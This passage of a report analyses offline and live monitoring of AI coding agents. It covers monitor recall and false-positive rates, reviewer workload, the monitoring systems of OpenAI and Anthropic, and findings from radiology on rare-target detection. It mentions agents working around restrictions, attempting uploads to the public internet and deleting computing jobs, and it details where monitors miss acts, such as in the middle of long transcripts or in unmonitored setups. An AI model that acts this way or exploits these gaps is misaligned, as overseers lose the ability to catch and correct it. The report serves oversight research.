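Length may not explain the whole difference. The prompt for each ledger asked for facts relevant to one kind of violation, whereas the monitor that read full transcripts looked for anything concerning and was told that a lack of explicit authorization was not in itself suspicious. Refusals also affected the comparison. For one kind of payment violation, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge any full transcript shorter than 40,000 tokens, apparently because it interpreted the request as asking for help with money laundering.

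Telling a monitor what to check can make it much more accurate, even when the text it reads is not shortened. In one experiment in *The Oversight Gap*, monitors had to notice when a reply contained the wrong kind of data, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. Asking them to check whether the value suited the field raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%.

The ledger study also found that transcript length alone had little effect when the monitor had an explicit rule. On SHADE-Arena's one-action rules, the 12B model reading full transcripts scored 0.870 on the shortest third of them and 0.859 on the longest third, which ran from 38,000 to 63,000 tokens.

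Models differ in how well they cope with long sessions. In one experiment in *The Oversight Gap*, monitors had to judge whether one customer's reply contained another customer's data. The task was designed so that a single transcript could not answer the question, and monitors given only one were at chance at every length. When monitors also received a second run of the same request and a rule for comparing the runs, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B did well on short sessions and badly on long ones, losing up to 39 percentage points of accuracy between 2 and 64 turns. The other five monitors stayed level or improved. A company could not detect such a failure from an average across models, so it has to test its own monitor on long sessions.

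The best evidence that length matters comes from much longer transcripts. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors on transcripts in which a coding agent did something dangerous. They adjusted the prompts so that each monitor flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. The monitors missed the dangerous act 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless work came before it.

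Dangerous acts in the middle of a transcript were the hardest to notice. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the dangerous session and 100,000 after it, a monitor that answered without first reasoning caught 5% of cases. *Classifier Context Rot* reports a much smaller decline for Opus 4.6 when it could reason at length. Reminders to look for dangerous actions, placed after every tool call, helped with obvious cases but not with subtle ones in the middle of long transcripts.

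Besides catching dangerous acts sooner, checking more often during a session also helped the monitor detect them, because they were still recent when it checked. However, rereading the session from the start at every check takes much more compute. Ten evenly spaced checks of an 800,000-token session would process 4.4 million tokens, 5.5 times as many as a single check at the end.

A company with sessions of about 84,000 tokens has less reason to worry about length than one with sessions ten times as long, but shorter inputs can still help for other reasons. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that monitors often did better with less information about the agent's reasoning and actions.

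### Records that link back to the evidence

A reader who doubts a ledger entry has to search the transcript for the passage behind it. Sun and colleagues avoid this search by linking every part of the record to its source. Their software cuts the transcript into pieces and keeps each one's original text and location. It then groups the pieces by what the user asked, what the agent did and how it responded, and arranges the groups by task. The software uses fixed rules for all of this, not a language model, so the record cannot contain an invented event.

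The method was tested with eight monitors on 100 real coding sessions. The monitors had to find decisions that the user ought to check and identify the supporting evidence. The correct answers came from the user's later complaints, which the monitors did not see. Seven of the eight monitors scored better on all three measures with the linked record than with the original transcript. Claude Sonnet 5 improved the most, and its score for finding the decision rose from 0.378 to 0.480. The eighth monitor, one of the GPT-5.6 models, did slightly worse on two of the measures.

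Sun and colleagues ran two more experiments, using code and its documentation instead of transcripts. In one, they deleted requirements from the documents. In the other, they changed the software's behavior in ways its existing tests did not detect. The linked record again helped most monitors on most measures.

Even with the linked record, no monitor scored above 0.52 out of a perfect 1 for finding the decision in real sessions. The tests covered all kinds of consequential choices in software work, most of them innocent, so the scores can't be compared with the AUCs for detecting sabotage. Because the record keeps the original text, it organizes a transcript more than it shortens it. A ledger with such links could be short and easy to verify, but none of these experiments tested one.

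### Catching more by flagging more

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall. Monitors that judged each step as it happened caught 77% of the harmful tasks on average. Using Anthropic's hierarchical summarization on the steps of each task improved the monitors' detection by up to 13%. The gain was larger with Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

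The score counts only harmful tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would get 100%. Without results on harmless sessions, we cannot tell whether the summaries helped the monitors recognize harm or just made them more likely to flag any session.

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, show that a detection rate can be misleading on its own. They asked monitors to approve or reject batches of planned actions before an agent carried them out. They paired each bad batch with a good one that differed in a single action. The next table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on online shopping tasks.

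| Actions in the batch | Bad batches rejected | Good batches rejected | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 95.3 |
| 2 | 100% | 19.4% | 80.6 |
| 3 | 100% | 32.3% | 67.7 |
| 5 | 100% | 74.2% | 25.8 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The monitor detected more bad behavior when it reviewed eight actions at a time than when it reviewed one, but only because it rejected every batch of eight, so its verdicts couldn't separate good batches from bad ones. All six monitors tested made this distinction best when they reviewed one or two actions at a time.

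The main problem was that the monitor did not have the results of actions that had not yet run. When Han and colleagues restored those results for one monitor, Llama 3.3 70B, the difference for batches of eight rose from 3.5 to 49 percentage points. In offline monitoring, the log normally includes the results. The longer batches also came with shorter prompts, so the experiment does not show that monitors do worse because logs are long.

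### What benchmark scores leave out

Bad sessions are far more common in these benchmarks than in real use. Half of the SHADE-Arena transcripts contained a harmful side task, compared with 1 session in 20,000 in the running example. This does not directly inflate AUC, which compares one bad session with one harmless session regardless of how common each is. But the benchmarks contain too few harmless sessions to measure a low false-positive rate. If a monitor raised no false alarms on 150 harmless transcripts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 2% by the rule of three, or 2,000 false alarms a week for the company. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless transcripts without a false alarm.

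AUC can also hide poor recall at the low false-positive rates that a company can tolerate. Suppose monitor A scores half of the bad sessions above every harmless one, but cannot distinguish the other half from harmless sessions. Monitor B scores half of the harmless sessions below every bad one, but cannot distinguish the rest from bad sessions. Both have an AUC of 0.75. If the company accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, A catches just over 50% of the bad sessions and B catches 2%.

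Something similar happened in the ledger study. On the SHADE-Arena rules about several facts, the 12B and 31B models reading full transcripts had almost the same AUC, 0.706 and 0.713. But when Nagarajan and colleagues capped the false-positive rate at 10%, the 12B model caught 6% of the violations and the 31B model 45%. The narrative ledger caught 60%, a much larger advantage over the 12B model than the AUCs suggest. A false-positive rate of 10% would give the company 10,000 false alarms a week, however. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* reports recall at a rate of 1%, which is more useful to a company, though that rate would still produce 1,000 false alarms a week.

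The ledger study's main comparisons also used small models, and a leading model might make better use of a full transcript. To fit the models' limits, Nagarajan and colleagues excluded SHADE-Arena transcripts longer than 65,536 tokens, about 11% of those available. The average session in the running example is longer than this cutoff, so a ledger of it would save more reading than a ledger of a shorter session but would also have to leave out more.

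## Screening all logs and reading only some of them in full

A company can avoid choosing between short records and full logs by using two-stage review, in which a monitor that is cheap to run reads every log and passes the few that look suspicious to a more careful reader. The second reader rejects the monitor's false alarms. How well this works depends largely on how many false alarms there are.

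### What share of the flags is real

Let p be the base rate, s the monitor's recall and f its false-positive rate. Out of N sessions, the monitor flags Nsp bad ones and Nf(1 − p) harmless ones. The share of flags that are real, called precision, is therefore

Precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the company's monitor has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a week with 100,000 sessions, five of them bad, it flags 3.5 bad sessions and 100 harmless ones on average. Only about 1 in 30 flagged logs is bad, but that is still far better than reading logs at random, when only 1 in 20,000 is bad.

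| False-positive rate | False alarms a week | True flags a week | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.35% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3.5 | 3.4% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3.5 | 26% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 3.5 | 78% |

Better recall raises precision only slightly when bad sessions are this rare. Perfect recall would raise precision from 3.4% to 4.8%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 6.5%. Half of the flags would be real only if the monitor flagged about 1 in 28,600 harmless sessions.

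On a benchmark where half of the transcripts are bad, the same monitor would have a precision of 99.9%. To predict its own workload, a company needs the monitor's recall and false-positive rate separately, along with its own base rate of bad transcripts.

The share of harmless sessions that get flagged also depends on whether the monitor checks single tool calls or whole sessions. If it checks each of a session's 42 tool calls separately and flags the session when any of them looks bad, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per call becomes about 4% per session, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, a monitor that wrongly flags one call in a session will probably wrongly flag others in the same session, so the rate per session would be lower.

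### Forty hours of reading a week

Suppose the company can pay for 40 hours of human reading a week. Reviewers take 20 minutes to read a transcript and recognize 90% of the bad acts in it. They take one minute to read a summary, but summaries include only 70% of bad acts, and reviewers recognize 80% of the ones included.

| Use of the 40 hours | Sessions read | Chance of catching a given bad act | Average result with five bad sessions a week |
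|---|---|---|---|
| Random transcripts | 120 | 0.1% | One catch every three and a half years |
| Random summaries | 2,400 | 1.3% | One every 15 weeks |
| Flagged transcripts, 0.1% false-positive rate | About 103 | 63% | Three a week |
| Flagged transcripts, 1% false-positive rate | 120 of about 1,003 | 7.5% | One every two to three weeks |

Random reading catches few bad acts because it covers so few sessions. Reviewers who read full transcripts get through only 0.12% of them, and recognize 90% of the bad acts in those. Reading summaries instead raises coverage to 2.4%, which more than makes up for the evidence the summaries leave out. Screening flags 70% of bad acts. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, reviewers can read every flagged transcript and recognize 90% of the bad acts in them, so they catch 63% overall. If the rate is 1%, they have time for only 12% of the flagged transcripts,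 and their chance of catching a bad act falls to about 8%.

At an ordinary reading pace, 20 minutes covers less than 8% of an average transcript. Allowing 20 minutes is reasonable for a flagged session if the monitor cites the passage that triggered the flag, because the reviewer can go straight to it. Someone who opens a random transcript would have to read all of it. Forty hours would then cover about nine transcripts, so the table overstates how well random reading works, though random reading still ranks last.

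The monitor's recall could be far below 70% without changing the ranking. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, screening beats random summaries as long as the monitor catches more than about 1.5% of bad sessions. The result is much more sensitive to the false-positive rate. The monitor raises 103 or 104 flags in an average week and reviewers can read 120, so random variation alone would push the number of flags past that limit about one week in twenty. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the cap that Nagarajan and colleagues used in one of their comparisons, reviewers would catch only 0.8% of bad acts, fewer than with random summaries and no monitor.

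The 63% also holds only if reviewers still recognize 90% of bad acts when about 29 of every 30 flags are false, and fatigue may well lower that recognition rate.

### More flags than anyone can read

If reviewers have time for R flagged transcripts a week, pick them at random, and recognize a share r of the bad acts in them, while the monitor raises F flags, then

P(caught) = s × r × min(1, R/F)

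When F is larger than R, monitoring more logs doesn't help. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor that read only 12% of the company's logs would raise about 120 flags, and reviewers would still catch 7.5% of bad acts, as they do when the monitor reads every log. Outsiders therefore learn little from a claim that monitors cover all of a company's logs unless they also know what share of the flags somebody reads.

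The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Suppose it cuts the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% but also cuts recall from 70% to 40%. Reviewers would then catch 36% of bad acts, almost five times as many as before. Reading the most suspicious sessions first has a similar effect.

Reviewers could also start with summaries of the flagged sessions. Reading about 1,003 summaries takes 17 hours, which leaves 23 hours for reading the most suspicious transcripts. At the retention and recognition rates above, reviewers would catch 35% of bad acts if 23 hours is enough to read every transcript that still looks suspicious after its summary.

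Adding a second monitor can reduce the share of bad acts that reviewers catch. Suppose the company runs two monitors, each with 70% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. If it escalates every session that either one flags, recall rises to 91%, but the number of flags roughly doubles to 204, which is more than the reviewers can read. They then catch 48% of bad acts, down from 63% with one monitor. If the company escalates only the sessions that both monitors flag, false alarms almost disappear, but recall falls to 49% and the catch rate to 44%. The second monitor helps only if the company also hires more reviewers or finds a faster way to sort the flags.

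Queues also overflow when the problems are real and common. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026, people had to judge every training environment its monitors flagged, and faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

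### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that its most powerful models were monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything an agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and reasoning. The more severe cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. OpenAI had found agents working around restrictions to finish a task, for instance by trying to upload files to the public internet. It had not found any sabotage or scheming.

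Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, and it came mainly from custom or local setups. If the running example's five weekly bad sessions were spread evenly over all traffic, a gap of 0.1% would contain about one every four years. But agents in unusual setups may have unusual permissions, so the gap could matter more than its size suggests.

Sending cases to people within 30 minutes is useful only if somebody is there to read them, and round-the-clock staffing costs much more than the reading alone. The company in the running example needs about 35 hours a week to read its flags, but keeping one reviewer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time people, who would spend about four-fifths of their time waiting. A company can reduce this cost by giving its on-call staff other work, or by reserving the fast handover for severe cases, as OpenAI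 does.

OpenAI later added more automated stages. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) lists four that come before the human response, in this order: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Activation probes are small classifiers that look for signs of trouble in a model's internal computations.

Screening in layers can cost much less than having a strong model read everything. Suppose there are two layers, and the strong model costs ten times as much per token as the cheap one. If the cheap model reads everything and escalates 1% of sessions to the strong model, the total cost is 1 + 0.01 × 10, or 1.1 times the cost of the cheap model alone. Having the strong model read everything would cost ten times as much as the cheap model alone. However, layering lowers recall, because the strong model is never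 run on sessions the cheap one missed.

It is harder to judge how much misbehavior OpenAI's system catches. The company says its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior.

### Anthropic's published sampling rates

Anthropic divides its internal traffic by risk and samples each part at a different rate. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the monitoring section of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, which describes the system as of mid-July. One monitor reads only the model's output, including its reasoning. A fuller monitor also reads the input, which normally contains the earlier part of the session.

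| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic through Anthropic's programming interface with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
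| Any traffic, as an additional sample | Input and output | 0.02%, not consistently |
| Anything the output-only monitor flags | Input and output | All |

The 25% rate covers more activity than it seems to, because each sampled exchange includes earlier ones from the same session. If a session has 42 tool calls, all in the 25% group, and every input contains the whole session so far, a bad act at a random point has a 93% chance of appearing in at least one sampled exchange. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance would be 4%. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's analysis of the document, puts actual coverage at roughly half of the tokens from common agent software. This is lower than 93%, probably because many tool calls don't count as potentially impactful.

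A second stage then filters out common false alarms, summarizes what remains and passes the most worrying cases to researchers. They read about 50 trajectories (records of agents' work) a week. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 17 hours.

Anthropic reported in its April 2026 risk update that an early version of the fuller monitor, which answered without reasoning first, flagged 92% of synthetic transcripts of dangerous behavior and 0.3% of real internal traffic. A version that reasoned first flagged all of the synthetic transcripts, but also 1% of real traffic. For the company in the running example, the version that reasoned first would produce 700 more flags a week.

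The second stage discarded 95% of the fuller monitor's flags, which would reduce 1,000 false alarms to about 50. Anthropic planted five bad transcripts in a day's traffic, and four of them got through both stages to reviewers. If a filter like this kept 80% of the real flags in the running example, reviewers would catch about 50% of bad acts (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) instead of 7.5%. But the test had only five cases, so its result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%.

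The filter's criteria also affect what people see. The first stage flagged two incidents in which Claude accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a reviewer. Anthropic thinks this was because the second stage concentrated on its list of catastrophic risks. According to thezvi, the August figures show that the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but also discarded most of the true positives in two of the tests.

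These rates are partly out of date. On August 31, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents involving its most advanced models.

GovAI knew of no other companies that had published information about their offline monitoring, and it judged that outsiders could not work out the overall effectiveness of either system. It recommends that companies report:

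- the share of output they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, and the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection.

If the tests used realistic attacks, which GovAI also asks for, an outsider could use these figures to estimate most of what determines the chance of catching a bad act in time. Knowing only that a monitor flagged 95% of attacks would not be enough, because a later filter might discard the flagged attacks.

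### Checks triggered by the next action

Both companies' offline systems find an action after it has happened. When the intervention window is shorter than the review lag, a company can prevent the harm only by checking the action before it runs. Having a model check every action takes a lot of compute, because the model has to read enough of the session each time to understand the action. Triggered review uses simple rules to select the actions worth checking.

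Zhang, Yang and Xu built such a system for *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026). Some of its rules check only the action the agent is about to take, such as a shell command or a file edit. Others check for sequences, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule matches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the task, the agent's recent history and the pending action, and judges the action benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the system flags the agent, blocks the action and shuts the agent down.

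A model also wrote the rules. It started with a single rule, which sent every action that could change something or release information to the auditor, along with a general set of instructions for judging it. Over five rounds, it revised the rules and the instructions after seeing examples of missed attacks and false alarms. Zhang and colleagues kept a revision only if it raised the score

J = recall − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (token cost / token cost at the start)

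They tested the result on recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office tasks in which agents sometimes do harm because of a malicious request or carelessness. The test set had 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones, all from tasks that the rule-writing model had not seen.

| Method | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
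| Original rule and instructions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Revised rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised system used 69% fewer tokens than checking every action and flagged nine percentage points fewer of the unsafe runs. This is a good tradeoff for a company with a fixed budget. With the same average of 14,600 tokens per run, the company could check every action in only 31% of its runs, which would flag about 25% of all unsafe runs.

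Full checking caught ten unsafe runs that the revised system missed. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action. In the other five, the auditor examined the relevant actions but judged them too mildly, so better rules would catch at most half of these runs.

The false-positive rate is less certain than the recall. The rates of 11.8% and 5.9% represent only eight and four flagged safe runs. On a separate validation set, the revised system flagged 24.2% of the safe runs. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as flagged whenever Claude refused to judge it. Claude refused mostly on malicious runs, so this rule may have raised the measured recall.

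Even with a false-positive rate of 5.9%, the system would shut down about 5,900 harmless sessions a week in the running example. A false alarm in offline review takes a reviewer 20 minutes and the agent's user notices nothing, but one in a live check interrupts someone's work. Live checks therefore need a much lower false-positive rate or a narrower scope.

Irreversible actions are the natural place to start live checks. In the public coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents ran about one irreversible command for every five sessions. At that rate, the company's agents would run 20,000 a week, so a live check on these commands would examine only about 0.5% of the roughly 4.2 million weekly tool calls. If the check wrongly stopped 0.1% of the harmless commands it examined, it would cause 20 interruptions a week, few enough for a person to resolve each one while the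 agent waits.

If a company can undo an action, reviewing it later is usually good enough and doesn't slow the agent down. Anthropic likewise treats its offline monitoring as a significant defense against threats it can recover from. A keyword rule will miss some irreversible actions, so a company that checks some actions live still has to review the full record afterward.

### Whether to monitor everything

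If monitors read only a random quarter of sessions, reviewers can catch at most about a quarter of the bad ones. Full coverage also helps detect harm that no single session reveals. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company had to look across many requests to catch several attacks by people using a compromised account or access key.

The same analysis describes an incident that monitoring did not cover. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

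Screening every log costs less than it may seem. An agent that makes 42 tool calls processes its growing transcript at every step. If the transcript grows steadily to 84,000 tokens, the agent processes roughly 1.8 million tokens in total. A monitor that reads the finished transcript once processes about 5% as many. The monitor's cost is more than 5% of the agent's, because providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and using several monitors raises it further. OpenAI uses several, according to one of its researchers, partly so that a model is not the only judge of its own behavior. A company can limit the cost by having only its cheapest monitor read every log.

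Privacy is a harder problem, especially when the logs belong to customers. Monitoring across sessions requires storing them, and some customers buy AI services on the condition that the provider stores nothing. Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, which would override that preference. Attackers can steal stored logs, which may contain trade secrets or medical details. The case for full monitoring is stronger for a company's own agents, because the company already owns the data and the agents may have access to its most sensitive systems.

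A monitor can screen every log while people read only a few. If the monitor's false-positive rate is 0.1%, reviewers open about 100 harmless sessions a week, compared with almost 5,000 if they read a random 5% of all sessions. Reducing false alarms therefore also protects privacy. To protect it further, a company could show reviewers only the passage that the monitor cites and require a reason for opening the rest of the session.

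### Reading logs that nobody flagged

With 70% recall, the monitor misses an average of 1.5 bad sessions a week, and nobody will read them if reviewers open only flagged sessions. If reviewers confirm three bad sessions in a week, there could have been five in total, or there could have been 50 and the monitor missed nearly all of them. Reading flagged sessions shows what share of the flags are false alarms, but reviewers also have to read some unflagged sessions to estimate what share of those are bad.

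After reading the flags, reviewers have about five and a half hours left in the 40-hour budget, enough to read 16 random transcripts a week at 20 minutes each, or 832 a year. If they recognize 90% of bad acts and find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.4% of sessions, or 400 a week, so the sample can't confirm that the monitor misses only one or two. It is useful for finding common problems that nobody told the monitor to look for. If 1% of sessions contained such a problem, a year's sample would almost certainly include several examples.

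Anthropic's researchers have done some reading of this kind, spending tens of hours on transcripts that the company's training monitors and automated tests had scored. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on the scores, and found few important problems that the monitors and tests had missed. Anthropic's offline monitoring similarly gives the fuller monitor an additional 0.02% sample, although a model does the first reading. In the running example, a 0.02% sample would be 20 sessions a week.

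thezvi argues that every output should have at least a small chance of review, no matter how harmless it looks, because a category that nobody ever checks depends entirely on the designers' belief that it is safe. He would also have monitors flag anything they cannot explain, even if it fits no known kind of misbehavior. That would help with unfamiliar failures, but it would add false alarms to a queue that may already be full. Random reading has a fixed cost, which the company can set in advance.

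A stronger model can extend the sample. If it read a random 1% of unflagged sessions, it would process about 84 million tokens a week, a hundredth of what the first monitor reads. Over a year, this sample would have a 54% chance of including at least one of the sessions the first monitor missed.

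## How well people spot rare events in large batches

The 63% catch rate for screening assumes that reviewers recognize 90% of the bad acts in the logs they open. Studies of people searching X-rays and other images suggest reviewers would do worse, because people miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

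In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner used an artificial baggage-screening task to show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. The researchers took 100 mammograms (breast X-rays), 50 with cancer and 50 without, and slipped them into the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but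 only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real. A comparison that changed only the frequency was impossible because radiologists would notice if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with cancer as rare as in the clinic would need thousands of normal mammograms.

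*The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection in a baggage-screening game rose with the logarithm of a target's frequency. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

In the running example, 0.005% of all sessions are bad, so a reviewer who opens logs at random will find about one bad session in every 20,000. If a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% selects the logs, 3.4% of those the reviewer reads are bad. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the share is only 0.35%, about the same as the share of women with cancer in North American breast screening. Reducing false alarms may therefore help reviewers recognize bad logs as well as save them time.

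However, the game's players responded to how often each kind of target appeared, not just to how often any target did. Even if 3.4% of the logs in a pile are bad, a malicious software package might appear only once a year. If reviewers missed 30% of the bad acts they read instead of 10%, the company would catch 49% of all bad acts instead of 63%.

### Why people miss what is rare

One explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. This is often sensible. If p is the share of cases that are bad, a reader who wants to minimize the expected cost of errors should report a case when

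P(evidence if bad) / P(evidence if harmless) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, a reader should report a case only when the evidence favors "bad" by more than 1 to 1 if half of the cases are bad, or by more than 99 to 1 if only 1% are. But if a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the required ratio when 1% of cases are bad falls to about 0.1 to 1, so the reader should report even cases that look fairly innocent. Evans and colleagues suggest that people carry the everyday habit of doubting rare events into work where a miss does great harm.

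A stricter threshold should reduce false alarms as well as detections. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists wrongly reported 20% of the cancer-free cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference was not statistically significant. Evans and colleagues also cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not change radiologists' AUC, which is consistent with a changed threshold because changing the threshold would not affect AUC.

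A stricter threshold may not explain all of the extra misses in the clinic. The standard model assumes that suspicion scores for cancer and cancer-free cases follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, a threshold strict enough to reduce false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses from 12% to only about 17%. The misses beyond 17% could reflect a less careful search, but with 50 cases of each kind, they could also be due to chance.

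People also seem to stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes shorter searches of target-free images as a typical result of low prevalence. Eye-tracking studies find that people often miss rare targets because they never look directly at them. A log reviewer who stopped early could close the transcript before reaching a harmful command.

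Mind wandering may explain much of why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the images. After a quarter of the 1,420 searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering was associated with more misses, and once the analysis included it, prevalence added little to most predictions of accuracy. Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity has some direct effect, because their statistical evidence against such an effect was weak and two decades of earlier research support it.

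### Getting worse over a session

The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection as someone spends longer on a task. It differs from the prevalence effect, which can cause a miss on the first case of the day. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments used brief signals, which observers missed if their attention lapsed. A mammogram, like a log, stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

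A large trial in England tested whether readers get worse as they work through a batch of mammograms in breast screening, where two people read every mammogram. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 37,688 batches, with a median of 35 women each, to be read by both readers in the same order or from opposite ends. If readers do get worse, two people working in the same order would both be at their worst for the last women in the batch, while opposite orders would give those women one fresh reader.

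The trial covered 1.19 million women, and the order made no difference to cancer detection. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order. A later analysis of individual readers found no decline in cancer detection between the first case and the fortieth. The share of women that a reader wanted to call back for more tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, so readers raised fewer false alarms.

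Taylor-Phillips and colleagues considered whether the sessions were too short to show a vigilance decrement. Forty cases take 20 to 30 minutes, and the decrement is usually complete after 25 to 35 minutes, so at least part of it should have appeared. The trial did not control breaks or working hours, and its readers were experienced specialists, so its results are weak evidence of how someone would perform when reading logs for a whole afternoon.

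Detection declined slightly in longer batches. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analyzed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. They adjusted for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists, and excluded the first three cases in each batch.

| Position in the batch | Cancers recognized | Healthy women reported as suspicious |
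|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% |
| 60th | 87.7% | 4.8% |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% |

The study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had reported it, so the true detection rates are lower than reported. Before adjustment, the detection rate fell much more steeply, from 93.2% in the first three positions to 83.7% after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues suspect that staff sometimes told radiologists about suspicious cases, and that the radiologists then read those first.

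Reading suspicious cases first would also leave fewer cancers in the rest of the batch, so part of the later decline could be a prevalence effect. A company that sorts its flags by suspicion score could create the same problem, because reviewers would reach the least suspicious logs after a long run of false alarms. Moving a few high-scoring logs later in the queue might help, but it would delay their review.

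### What batching does by itself

Batching changes when people read cases, but it doesn't make bad cases rarer. Studies have tested its effect by comparing radiologists who read mammograms in uninterrupted batches with radiologists who read them between other tasks. Backmann and colleagues cite two such studies from 2005, including one by Burnside and colleagues, in which batch reading reduced the number of women called back without affecting cancer detection.

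*Batch Reading and Interrupted Interpretation of Digital Screening Mammograms* (2021) found the same in more recent records. Radiologists called back 9.98% of women after batch reading and 11.3% after interrupted reading, and detection rates did not differ significantly. The radiologists were not randomly assigned to batch or interrupted reading, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

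The benefit may depend on how many false alarms a reader already raises. AuntMinnie's *COVID-19 shows that offline mammography reading reduces recall rates* reports no significant change among radiologists who were already marking fewer than 10% of mammograms as abnormal. *Impact of Immediate Interpretation of Screening Tomosynthesis Mammography on Performance Metrics* found no difference between immediate and delayed reading after adjusting for the women's age and other characteristics.

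When batching helps, it seems to help quickly. In *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading of Breast Cancer Screening*, Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024) studied 121,652 examinations and found that the adjusted false-positive rate fell from 11.5% to 9.4% after three examinations in a row, while cancer detection did not change significantly. This early drop seems more likely to come from readers settling into the task than from fatigue.

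On this evidence, reading cases together for half an hour does not make people noticeably worse at finding rare ones, and it may make them better at dismissing harmless ones. Detection falls by a few percentage points in very long batches. The 18-point difference between the clinic and the laboratory in the mammogram experiment suggests that rarity affects detection more than batch length does. A company that switches from weekly to daily reviews can therefore expect to find misbehavior earlier, but it has little reason to expect its reviewers to become better at spotting it.

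If the number of flags doubles but the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have half as much time for each log, however the company schedules the reading.

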